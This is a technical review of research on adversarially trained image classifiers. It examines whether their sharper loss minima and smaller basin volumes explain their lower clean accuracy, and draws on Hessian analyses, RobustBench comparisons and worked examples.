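# Why adversarially robust models have sharper minima, and whether smaller basin volume explains their lower accuracy

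## What are adversarial training, sharpness and basin volume?

Adversarial training is a method of training neural networks to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. It is used mainly in image classification, where an attacker can make a network misidentify an object by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Networks trained this way resist such attacks far better than ordinary ones, but they usually make more mistakes on unaltered images.

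A network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts until the loss (a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are on the training data) is low. Around the weights that adversarial training finds, the loss appears to rise faster than usual when the weights change slightly. Researchers call such a solution sharp. A sharp solution should occupy a smaller volume in the space of all possible weights, and this volume is central to one family of theories about why neural networks work. One possible explanation for the lost accuracy is therefore that robust networks end up in small regions of weight space, and that small regions contain worse classifiers. Judging this explanation requires careful definitions, because several of these terms have more than one meaning in the literature.

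### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early demonstration. It took a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. This changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the day. Such small changes work because they add up. If a model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then moving every pixel by ε in the direction that helps the attacker shifts the score by εmn, and n is large for any image. Models simpler than deep networks are also vulnerable. The error rate of a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% once the attacker could move each pixel by 0.25.

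*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example for an input x that a classifier puts in the correct class. It is any valid input within distance ε of x that the classifier puts in a different class. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the straight-line length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many.

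Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L(θ, x, y) small on average over inputs x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each input with the worst one the attacker could reach, which gives a min-max problem:

> min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

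The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training usually approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes repeated small steps on the input in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the input back inside the budget after each step. Each round of training runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The approximation looks decent, because when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly and showed no outliers.

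Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. An attack can miss perturbations that would fool the model, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, and weak attacks can greatly overestimate it. The standard test today is Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, which combines four different attacks and has no settings to tune. They ran it on more than 50 published models and found that 13 had robust accuracy more than ten percentage points lower than reported.

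### Two loss surfaces

The training loss, as a function of the weights, forms a surface with hills and valleys. Adversarial training involves two such surfaces. The clean loss surface gives the loss on unperturbed training inputs, and the adversarial loss surface gives the loss on the worst perturbed versions of those inputs within the budget. Training moves the weights downhill on the adversarial surface, but clean accuracy depends on how the model behaves on clean inputs.

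*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a single weight, θ. There is one training input, x = 1, and the loss is log(1 + exp(θx)), which falls as θ becomes more negative. An attacker can move x by up to ε. When θ is positive, the attacker increases the loss most by raising x to 1 + ε, and when θ is negative, by lowering it to 1 − ε. In both cases the adversarial loss is log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)).

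| Weight θ | Clean loss | Adversarial loss, ε = 0.6 | Adversarial loss, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.78 | 2.31 |

With a budget of 0.6, making the weight more negative still lowers the adversarial loss, but by less than it lowers the clean loss. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can flip the sign of x, and the adversarial loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input. The clean loss has no minimum at that point.

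The same example shows why a claim about sharpness needs to specify which loss surface it describes. At θ = 0, the clean surface bends gently, with a slope of 0.5, while the adversarial surface for ε = 0.6 has a kink where its slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. At θ = −2, the adversarial surface is flatter, with a second derivative of about 0.034, compared with about 0.105 for the clean surface.

Published measurements differ on this choice. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measure flatness on the adversarial surface and warn that flatness on the clean surface cannot be expected to track robustness. Liu and colleagues compare adversarial surfaces at different perturbation budgets, and each budget gives a different function. Both choices are acceptable, but sharpness measured on the adversarial surface is only indirect evidence about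 a model's accuracy on clean images.

### Sharpness, basin volume and generalisation

The standard description of curvature is the Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for a small change v in the weights

> L(θ + v) ≈ L(θ) + ½ vᵀHv

Each eigenvalue λ of H gives the curvature in one direction, so moving a distance t in that direction raises the loss by about ½λt². *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar et al., 2016) calls a minimum sharp when many of these eigenvalues are large and positive, and flat when many are small. In the networks it tested, the loss around a sharp minimum rose steeply in only about 5% of directions and stayed fairly flat in most others.

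A network with ten million weights has a Hessian with a hundred trillion entries, so researchers rarely compute all of it. Some compute only its largest eigenvalue. Others change the weights and measure how much the loss rises, either by searching for the most damaging small change (the worst-case version) or by trying random changes (the average-case version). Stutz and colleagues could use random changes up to half the size of each layer's weights, but in the worst directions the loss rose sharply after changes of only half a percent of that size.

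All of these measures depend on the scale of the weights. Many networks compute the same function after their weights are rescaled, but rescaling changes the curvature. In a robust network studied by Stutz and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue was 1990. Doubling the weights lowered it to 505, and halving them raised it to 7936. Both changes are close to the factor of four that calculus predicts, and neither affected robustness. Measuring changes to the weights relative to their size, layer by layer, removes this problem. Without this step, raw eigenvalues are hard to compare between two networks.

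Basin volume is the size of the region around a solution where the loss stays below a chosen threshold. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, mostly set the threshold at a training loss of 0.1, and count only the points they can reach from the solution in a straight line without the loss crossing the threshold. To estimate the volume, they move away from the trained weights in random directions and measure the distance r at which the loss crosses the threshold. For a model with N weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N over those directions.

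Sharpness and volume are related but not interchangeable. If the loss in the basin were exactly quadratic and the threshold were c above the minimum, the basin's half-width along each Hessian eigenvector would be √(2c/λ), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Its volume would be proportional to one over the square root of the product of all N eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue is only one factor in that product, so it can increase while the volume stays the same if the basin widens enough in other directions.

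Because N is an exponent, basin volumes can also differ by enormous factors. Fan and colleagues note that a basin twice as wide in every direction has 2ᴺ times the volume, a number with about 300,000 digits for a model with a million weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied the region around the weights of Pythia 31M, a small language model, where its outputs stay almost unchanged (a stricter condition than low loss). They estimated the chance that randomly drawn starting weights would land in that region at one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Differences in volume are therefore given as differences in logarithms, and even a huge difference in volume may be slight per weight. Scherlis and Belrose use probabilities under the starting distribution partly because some plain volumes are infinite, since a weight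 with no effect on the output can take any value without changing the solution.

The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. It can be measured with clean accuracy or robust accuracy, and for robust models the robust gap tends to be very large. Much of that gap comes from robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training while the robust training loss keeps improving. Keskar and colleagues instead use "generalization gap" to mean the drop in test accuracy when training uses larger batches. The generalisation gap also differs from the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models. Suppose an ordinary network scores 100% on its training pictures and 95% on new ones, and a robust network scores 90% and 85%. The robust network is ten points less accurate, but both networks have a clean generalisation gap of five points.

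Two hypotheses connect these quantities to performance on new data. The first, the flat minima hypothesis, is that flatter minima generalise better. One argument for it is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss only slightly in a wide valley. Another is that weights in a wide valley need fewer digits to write down, which makes the model simpler.

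According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise because solutions that generalise fill most of the low-loss region of weight space, so training tends to land in them by chance.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of volume. The paper studies the volume of all the weights that fit the training data perfectly, wherever they lie, and asks how much of it belongs to networks that also do well on test data. Scherlis and Belrose, and Fan and colleagues, instead measure the region around one trained network. Many small basins can add up to a large total, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't infer from a small basin around one robust model how much of weight space robust models of that kind take up.

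### How much accuracy do robust models lose?

Training on attacked inputs does not necessarily lower clean accuracy. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an even mix of clean and attacked handwritten digits, its error rate on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. On harder images, training with strong attacks clearly lowers clean accuracy, but papers on robust models seldom report the size of the drop because they compare their models with other robust models.

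*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds the missing comparison with ordinary models for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores robust models with AutoAttack. The leaderboard has four tracks, each with its own dataset and budget. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and the ImageNet task has a thousand. The table gives the average clean accuracy of the ten most robust models on each track, and how far it falls below that of ordinary models trained without extra data.

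| Track | Clean accuracy, ten most robust models | Points below the best ordinary model | Points below the median ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 93.65% | 5.85 | 5.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 93.80% | 5.70 | 4.90 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 74.87% | 21.21 | 15.13 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 77.94% | 13.06 | 4.56 |

Part of these differences comes from architecture rather than adversarial training, since the best ordinary models often have different and better architectures. Bunzel therefore also compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same architecture, where a published score existed. Across all these exact matches, not only the top ten, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 4.0 with the ℓ2 budget, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These figures better measure the effect of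 adversarial training itself, though only 90 of the 186 models have an exact match and the ordinary scores come from other people's training runs.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, robust models published in 2020 averaged 84.6% clean accuracy, 14.9 points below the best ordinary model. Those from 2023 averaged 93.2%, 6.3 points below, and those from 2024 averaged 91.4%, 8.1 points below. The best ordinary score stayed at 99.5% throughout, so the narrowing came entirely from improvements in robust models. On ImageNet the gap fell from 30.0 points in 2020 to 13.7 in 2024. These yearly averages depend on which models were submitted, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single year's change. The smallest gap to the best ordinary model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, 4.27 points, belongs to a hybrid of a robust classifier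 and an ordinary one, so it is weak evidence about what a single adversarially trained network can do.

On the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 track, all nine robust models with an exact ordinary match have lower clean accuracy than that match, the closest by 0.84 points. Some other robust models score above their ordinary references, by up to 0.40 points. The most robust model on the track is one of these, with 95.51% clean accuracy, 0.17 points above its reference. But it is a WideResNet-70-16, for which Bunzel found no published ordinary score, so the reference is a different network from the same family, WideResNet-40-8. The track also allows only small perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and an ℓ∞ attack that moves all of them by 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the track's limit. A small loss of accuracy is about what one would expect from training against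 such small perturbations. On ImageNet, one robust model beats its exact match, by 0.39 points, although Bunzel favoured ordinary scores from original training recipes over improved ones.

Bunzel's list ends in 2024 and misses at least one stronger model. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large network on a web-scale collection of images and reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under ℓ∞ attack. The most robust ImageNet model on Bunzel's list has 78.8% and 62.1%. Scale has therefore improved both kinds of accuracy, and the ImageNet row in the table somewhat overstates how much clean accuracy the best robust models lose. But 83.9% is still about seven points below the best ordinary model, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to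 handle.

A network trained adversarially with budget ε usually has lower clean accuracy than one with the same architecture trained ordinarily on the same data, and it seems to sit at a sharper minimum in a smaller basin. The question is whether the smaller basin causes the lower accuracy. If it does, enlarging the basin while holding the budget and the robustness fixed would restore the lost accuracy. If adversarial training instead produces the sharpness and the extra errors by separate routes, the basin could grow and the errors remain.

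## Are the minima of robust models sharper?

Robust models probably have sharper minima on the adversarial loss surface, at least among the convolutional networks in the early studies. Measurements on the clean loss surface conflict, and most are weak evidence. On both surfaces, sharpness also depends on the size of the weights and on the network's confidence, which adversarial training lowers. Some of the extra sharpness may therefore have little to do with how well a network classifies.

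### Curvature of the adversarial loss

The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained networks with a range of perturbation budgets and compared the curvature of the loss at the end of training. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. They also trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0 to 8/255. A budget of 0 is ordinary training, so each series includes a baseline.

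They estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of each Hessian by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector in weight space and repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the direction of greatest curvature, so the vector gradually turns toward that direction, and the amount of stretching then gives the eigenvalue. Repeating the process with that direction removed gives the next eigenvalue. Software can compute the product of the Hessian and a vector directly, without writing out the whole Hessian.

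On both datasets, the top eigenvalues grew with the budget. Liu and colleagues plot them as curves, so the direction of the trend is clearer than its size.

They also tried to rule out the possibility that a larger budget simply makes the whole loss function larger, which would increase its second derivatives too. They divided the eigenvalues by the average adversarial loss at ten random settings of the weights, and the trend remained. But this correction changes almost nothing, because a network with random weights assigns roughly equal probability to the ten classes, so its loss is about log 10, or 2.303, whatever the budget. On CIFAR-10 the averages ran from 2.3034 with no budget to 2.3071 with the largest, a difference of less than 0.2%.

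The sharpness appeared in only a few directions. When Liu and colleagues moved the weights a short way in a random direction, the robust error did not change on either training or test images, but it rose steeply when they moved the weights along the top eigenvector. Keskar and colleagues saw a similar pattern around sharp minima in ordinary networks.

This result has two limitations. Liu and colleagues measured each network only on the loss surface for its own perturbation budget, so their results don't show whether robust networks are sharp on the clean loss surface. The networks trained with larger budgets also weren't strictly at minima. The gradient was almost zero at the end of ordinary training, but it stayed larger with larger budgets, and the weights were still fluctuating when training stopped.

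*Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) gives this trend some support in a simpler model, a classifier with no hidden layers.

### Adversarial training that starts from an ordinary network

Two earlier studies took networks that had already finished ordinary training and then trained them on attacked images. They reached opposite conclusions.

Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, expected adversarial training to flatten the loss surface and were surprised when it did not. They trained a ResNet-32 on clean CIFAR-10 images until it converged. Then they made one adversarial example from each training image, added these to the clean images, and trained for another 200 epochs on the combined dataset. They did this separately with three attacks: PGD; the fast gradient sign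 method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by ε in a single step; and stAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. In plots of the loss on two-dimensional slices through weight space, the clean network's surface looked smoothest, followed by those of the stAdv, PGD and FGSM networks, in that order.

This is weak evidence that robustness makes minima sharper. Prabhu and colleagues judged the plots by eye, and they do not specify whether the plotted loss was computed on clean images, attacked images or both. They also note that starting from a trained network may itself lead to a sharper minimum than training from scratch.

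A more basic problem is that the attacked images stayed the same for all 200 epochs, whereas adversarial training recomputes them against the current weights. A network can learn to classify a fixed set of attacked images without becoming robust, and the FGSM network seems to have done this. It classified 75.23% of FGSM images correctly but only 12.11% of PGD images, compared with 51.20% of PGD images for the PGD network and 52.98% for the stAdv network. The network with the roughest surface was therefore the least robust of the three.

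The ranking more closely follows how much each attack changes the image. On a measure of structural difference from the original, FGSM images scored about six times as high as PGD images and about 18 times as high as stAdv images. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that sharpness grows with the budget.

Clean accuracy does not follow the ranking either. It fell from 92.64% for the clean network to 91.05% with stAdv, 90.11% with FGSM and 87.34% with PGD, so the network with the roughest surface was not the least accurate. This suggests that roughness alone does not determine accuracy, though three networks are too few to settle much.

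Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, used a better measure of sharpness and found the reverse. They trained small convolutional networks normally for 100 epochs, then adversarially for only five epochs on MNIST or ten on CIFAR-10. They repeated this with five attacks, then computed the top 20 Hessian eigenvalues by power iteration on training images. The robust networks had noticeably smaller eigenvalues than the network they started from. Yao and colleagues concluded that adversarial training favours flat regions, and suggested using it to avoid sharp minima.

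| Study | Loss | Networks | Training | Sharpness of robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Adversarial, at each network's own budget | LeNet on MNIST, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 100 or 200 epochs, adversarial throughout | Higher, and rising with the budget |
| Prabhu and colleagues | Not specified | ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training to convergence, then 200 epochs on clean and fixed attacked images | Higher, judged by eye |
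| Yao and colleagues | Clean | Small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 100 ordinary epochs, then 5 or 10 adversarial ones | Lower |

Liu and Yao can both be right, because the same weights can be flat on the clean loss surface and sharp on the adversarial one, as at θ = 0 in the one-weight example. But the studies also differ in architecture, attack and length of training, so the choice of loss may not explain why their results differ.

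The training schedule is another good candidate for explaining the flatness. Yao and colleagues halved the learning rate (the size of each training step) every five epochs, from 0.01 to about 0.00000002 by epoch 100, then reset it to 0.01 for the adversarial phase. Large steps tend to drive a network out of sharp regions. In a quadratic valley with curvature above 2/η, gradient descent with learning rate η overshoots the bottom by more at each step, so the weights leave the valley. A few more epochs at the restored learning rate might therefore have flattened the network even if it had trained only on clean images. Yao and colleagues report no control network that had the extra epochs without the attacks. However, they tracked the largest eigenvalue during training and saw lower values under robust training, so the learning rate may not be the whole explanation.

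Recent theory is also compatible with their result. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) tracks the largest eigenvalue during adversarial training and shows that this training can reduce it in a deliberately minimal model.

It is also unclear how robust Yao's networks were. FGSM training raised accuracy on FGSM images of CIFAR-10 from 15.25% to 63.05%, but Yao and colleagues had computed those images against the original network. Images computed against the new network would probably fool it more often. The study shows that brief adversarial training can lower the curvature of the clean loss, but it is poor evidence about networks that were trained adversarially from the start and can withstand a modern attack.

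### Rescaling the weights

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a general objection to comparing the sharpness of different models' minima. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten doesn't change the output, but it can greatly change the curvature.

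Take a network with two weights and output w₂ · max(0, w₁x). Suppose there is one training example, with input 1 and target 1, and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Any pair of positive weights whose product is 1 fits it perfectly, and the largest eigenvalue at such a point is w₁² + w₂². With w₁ = w₂ = 1 it is 2. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 it is 100.01, although the two networks give the same output for every possible input. (Areas in weight space do not change in this example, because the rescaling stretches one axis as much as it squeezes the other. This is one way that the largest eigenvalue can be a misleading guide to volume.)

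Yao and colleagues reply that the objection does not apply to their work, because they train the same architecture in different ways and do not rescale the layers. This is a fair answer to the extreme cases, but training can also produce larger or smaller weights. By the factor-of-four rule described earlier, a network with weights 29% smaller would have eigenvalues twice as large, even if it computed the same function. Neither Liu nor Yao corrects the eigenvalues for the size of the weights.

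Prabhu and colleagues do make a correction, called filter normalisation. A filter is the small block of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image. To plot the loss, they choose a random direction d in weight space and rescale each filter's share of it to match the size of the trained filter:

> dᵢⱼ → (dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖) · ‖θᵢⱼ‖

Here θᵢⱼ is the j-th filter of layer i, and dᵢⱼ is the matching part of the random direction. A step of length 1 now changes each filter by its own norm, so a network with small weights no longer looks sharp merely because the steps are large relative to them.

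This solves only part of the problem. The plots still show only two random directions out of hundreds of thousands, while Liu and colleagues found that the sharpness is concentrated in a few. Filter normalisation also doesn't correct for the model's confidence, which can have a much larger effect than the size of the weights.

### Confident networks look flat

These networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. In a two-class model, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the score in favour of the correct class. Differentiating the loss twice with respect to z gives p(1 − p). If the score is a weight θ times an input x, the curvature with respect to the weight is

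> p(1 − p) · x²

The first factor depends only on confidence.

| Probability of the correct class, p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.000999 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |

A model that gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.8 is therefore about 160 times as sharp on that image as one that gives it 0.999, although both classify the image correctly.

The formula also explains why the adversarial surface in the one-weight example was flatter than the clean one at θ = −2. The attack lowers p from 0.88 to 0.69, which raises the first factor from 0.105 to 0.214. But it also shrinks the input from 1 to 0.4, which multiplies the curvature by 0.16, so the curvature falls overall, to 0.034. Lower confidence raises sharpness only if the rest of the formula stays about the same.

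Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived the equivalent formula for a network with any number of classes. They split the network into a feature extractor φ, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final layer of weights w, which turns those numbers into class scores. For one image, the trace of the Hessian with respect to w (the sum of all its eigenvalues) is

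> tr(H) = [ sum over classes j of ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) ] · ‖φ‖²

where ŷⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. With ten classes and the leftover probability spread evenly, the bracket is about 0.002 when the top probability is 0.999 and about 0.36 when it is 0.8, a ratio of nearly 180. The effect also reaches beyond the final layer. In networks built from ReLU units and linear or convolutional layers, the curvature of earlier layers comes from the final layer's curvature, carried backwards through the weights. If the final layer is perfectly flat, so is the rest.

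The effect can be large in practice. Yao and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 until its training loss was 0.001 or lower, which corresponds to a typical p of about 0.999. Its largest eigenvalue was 0.64 on the training images and 32.78 on the test images, where its accuracy was 77.68%. Both measurements used the same weights, so rescaling can't explain the 51-fold difference. The network was probably almost certain about the training images and much less certain, or wrong, about many of the test images.

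Walter and colleagues directly compared a ResNet-18 trained ordinarily on CIFAR-10 with one trained adversarially on the same data with a budget of 8/255. The trace for the final layer was about 0.6 in the ordinary network and 1.0 in the robust one. They call these values similar and attribute the difference to the robust network's lower confidence.

The ratio of 1.7 can be so much smaller than the 160 above because it compares averages over many images, and a few uncertain images can dominate an average. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability p of 0.999 on 95 images and 0.5 on five. The five uncertain images contribute 93% of the average value of p(1 − p). An ordinary network's loss can therefore be extremely flat on most images and still have substantial average sharpness.

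Raising a trained network's confidence can also flatten it without improving it. Walter and colleagues multiplied the final layer of an ordinary ResNet-18 by a constant s. This makes every prediction more confident but never changes which class ranks first, so clean accuracy stays the same. At s = 100 the network was very flat, and its accuracy under PGD attack rose from 0% to 93%. But it had not become robust, because it still misclassified every adversarial example that PGD had found for the original network. PGD follows the slope of the loss with respect to the image, and the scaling had flattened that slope so much that PGD could no longer find these examples.

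Measuring sharpness relative to the size of the weights doesn't solve this. Doubling the final layer raises p for an image from 0.999 to 0.999999, which reduces p(1 − p) by a factor of about 1,000. Correcting for the larger weights multiplies the measured sharpness by only four, so the network still looks about 250 times flatter on that image.

This makes the result of Liu and colleagues harder to interpret. Sharpness on the adversarial surface depends on the network's confidence on attacked images, which an attacker with a larger budget can push lower. Unless something else compensates, the eigenvalues should then rise with the budget even if the networks are otherwise alike. The sharpness would still be real in that the loss does rise faster when the weights move. But multiplying one layer by a constant can add or remove this sharpness without changing any classification, so it is unlikely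 on its own to explain why robust networks misclassify clean images.

The same effect makes Yao's result more puzzling. If their adversarial epochs lowered confidence, as adversarial training usually does, the networks should have become sharper on clean images. Something else must have outweighed the loss of confidence, possibly the restored learning rate.

### Why flatness can help robustness in networks that are not flat

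Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Uncanny Valley* that a flat loss surface protects a network against small changes to its inputs. They also found that adversarially trained networks are sharper around the images. These findings are compatible because flatness in the weights is only one of two things that protect a network.

The proof turns a change in the image into a change in the weights. An attack moves the image by some distance δ, and this moves the features φ by at most Lδ. The number L, called the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the features can change as the image changes. The final layer multiplies the features by w, so slightly altered features with the original weights give the same scores as the original features with slightly altered weights. If the loss barely rises when w changes, it barely rises under the attack either. At a minimum, the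 result is

> increase in loss ≤ δ²L²κ / (2r²) + a term in δ³

where r is a lower limit on the length of the feature vector, and κ is the relative sharpness, defined as ‖w‖² times tr(H).

Sharpness enters the main term only through the product L²κ, so a robust network can have a larger κ as long as its features respond slowly enough to changes in the image. Adversarial training appears to achieve this. In the 2025 paper, the robust ResNet-18 kept its loss nearly constant over image changes about 20 times as large as the ordinary network tolerated, despite its slightly larger trace. If the main term were exact and the final layers had weights of the same size, the ratio L/r would have to be about 26 times smaller in the robust network. The bound is loose, so this figure is only an illustration. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) gives more direct evidence. It compares an ordinary and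 an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and finds the robust one much flatter with respect to the image. Flatness with respect to the image is a different property from flatness with respect to the weights, and adversarial training directly targets only the first.

Yao and colleagues make a similar point with a simpler example. If the loss is (θx − y)², its curvature in the weight depends on x and its curvature in the input depends on θ, so neither can be inferred from the other. Yet the two were correlated among their ordinary networks. As they raised the batch size (the number of images per training step) from 16 to 2,048, the largest eigenvalue on CIFAR-10 training images rose from 0.64 to 80.18, and accuracy on attacked training images fell from 48% to 4%. So sharper networks can be less robust when training differs only in batch size, even if adversarial training produces sharper,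 more robust networks.

The protection from flatness is also very local. When Walter and colleagues flattened ordinary networks by scaling the final layer, the loss stayed almost constant for the first part of an attack and then rose sharply. The attack's ℓ2 budget was 0.025, a twentieth of the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Even at κ = 0, the guaranteed distance is finite because the δ³ term remains.

Beyond that distance, flatness can even be a sign of failure. In the 2024 experiments, PGD attacks on ordinary networks first moved the image to where the loss was sharp in the weights. Once the predicted label had changed, the sharpness fell to almost zero while the loss kept rising. The factor p(1 − p) explains this. It peaks at the boundary between two classes, where p = 0.5, and is just as small for a network that is confidently wrong, giving the correct class a probability of 0.001, as for one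 that gives it 0.999.

Walter and colleagues then repeated the attacks on WideResNets trained with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Under an attack of 12/255, the networks trained with budgets above 5/255 stayed in sharp regions, but an attack of 24/255 pushed them into flat regions as well. So an ordinary network can look flatter than a robust one on attacked images because the attack has succeeded so completely. Comparing both networks on the same adversarial surface could therefore be badly misleading.

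### What the measurements establish for each surface

The largest Hessian eigenvalues of the adversarial loss increase with the attack size used in training, when each network is evaluated at that same size. This held for two architectures on two datasets under full-length adversarial training, so the increase is reasonably well established for networks of this kind. Its magnitude is uncertain, and lower confidence on attacked images could account for some or even most of it.

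It is not settled whether robust networks have sharper minima on the clean surface. In the only measurement of many eigenvalues, robust networks were flatter, but they had trained adversarially for at most ten epochs. The only comparison after standard adversarial training found the robust network about two-thirds sharper, but it covered just the final layer, and the researchers attribute the difference to confidence. The plots from Prabhu and colleagues don't resolve the disagreement because it is unclear which loss they show. This is a problem for the idea that sharp minima reduce robust networks' clean accuracy, since sharpness on the clean surface is the more relevant kind but has weaker evidence.

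## Why does adversarial training increase curvature?

An attack can raise curvature in two ways. First, it makes the network less confident about the training images, which sharpens the loss. Second, the worst perturbation changes when the weights change, which adds curvature that ordinary training does not have. Both effects have exact formulas in logistic regression, but the arguments for deep networks are looser, and the usual measurements leave out the second effect.

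### An exact case

Take a logistic regression with weights w, where the label y is +1 or −1 and the score is w·x. An attacker can change x by any amount up to an ℓ2 length of ε. The most damaging change points straight against the correct answer, along the unit vector ŵ = w/‖w‖, and costs the correct class ε‖w‖ of score. The margin under attack is therefore

> m = y w·x − ε‖w‖

and the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). Write σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) for the probability that the model gives the correct class under attack. Differentiating the loss twice with respect to w gives the Hessian for one example:

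> H = σ(m)σ(−m) (yx − εŵ)(yx − εŵ)ᵀ + σ(−m) (ε/‖w‖) (I − ŵŵᵀ)

The first term is the ordinary Hessian, evaluated at the attacked input instead of the clean one. Its leading factor is p(1 − p), from the previous section.

The second term, which exists only under attack, adds the same curvature, σ(−m)ε/‖w‖, in every direction perpendicular to w. Moving w a distance t in any of these directions lengthens it by about t²/(2‖w‖), and each unit of length lets the attacker reduce the margin by ε. In a model of MNIST digits with 784 weights, this term adds curvature in 783 directions, while the first term adds it in only one direction per example.

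Suppose w = (2, 0), x = (1.5, 0.5) and y = 1. The table gives the eigenvalues at these weights for four budgets.

| Budget ε | Margin m | Largest eigenvalue, first term only | Eigenvalues of the full Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.113 | 0.113 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.131 | 0.138 and 0.023 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.098 | 0.200 and 0.033 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.438 and 0 |

Without an attack, the loss is flat in one direction. An attack budget of 0.5 more than doubles the confidence factor, from 0.045 to 0.105, but halves the squared length of yx − εŵ, from 2.5 to 1.25, so the first term grows only slightly. The second term supplies the rest of the increase in curvature and removes the flat direction.

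The third column is there because it is what researchers normally measure. As Feng and Paudice note in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, sharpness studies of adversarial training, including those of Liu and Yao, compute the Hessian with the adversarial examples held fixed, since differentiating through the attack costs too much. In logistic regression this leaves exactly the first term. In the table that term rises and then falls below its starting value, while the true largest eigenvalue almost quadruples. Published eigenvalues may therefore understate how sharp the adversarial surface is, and could even get the trend wrong. (The table keeps the weights the same throughout. Training with a different budget would also lead to different weights.)

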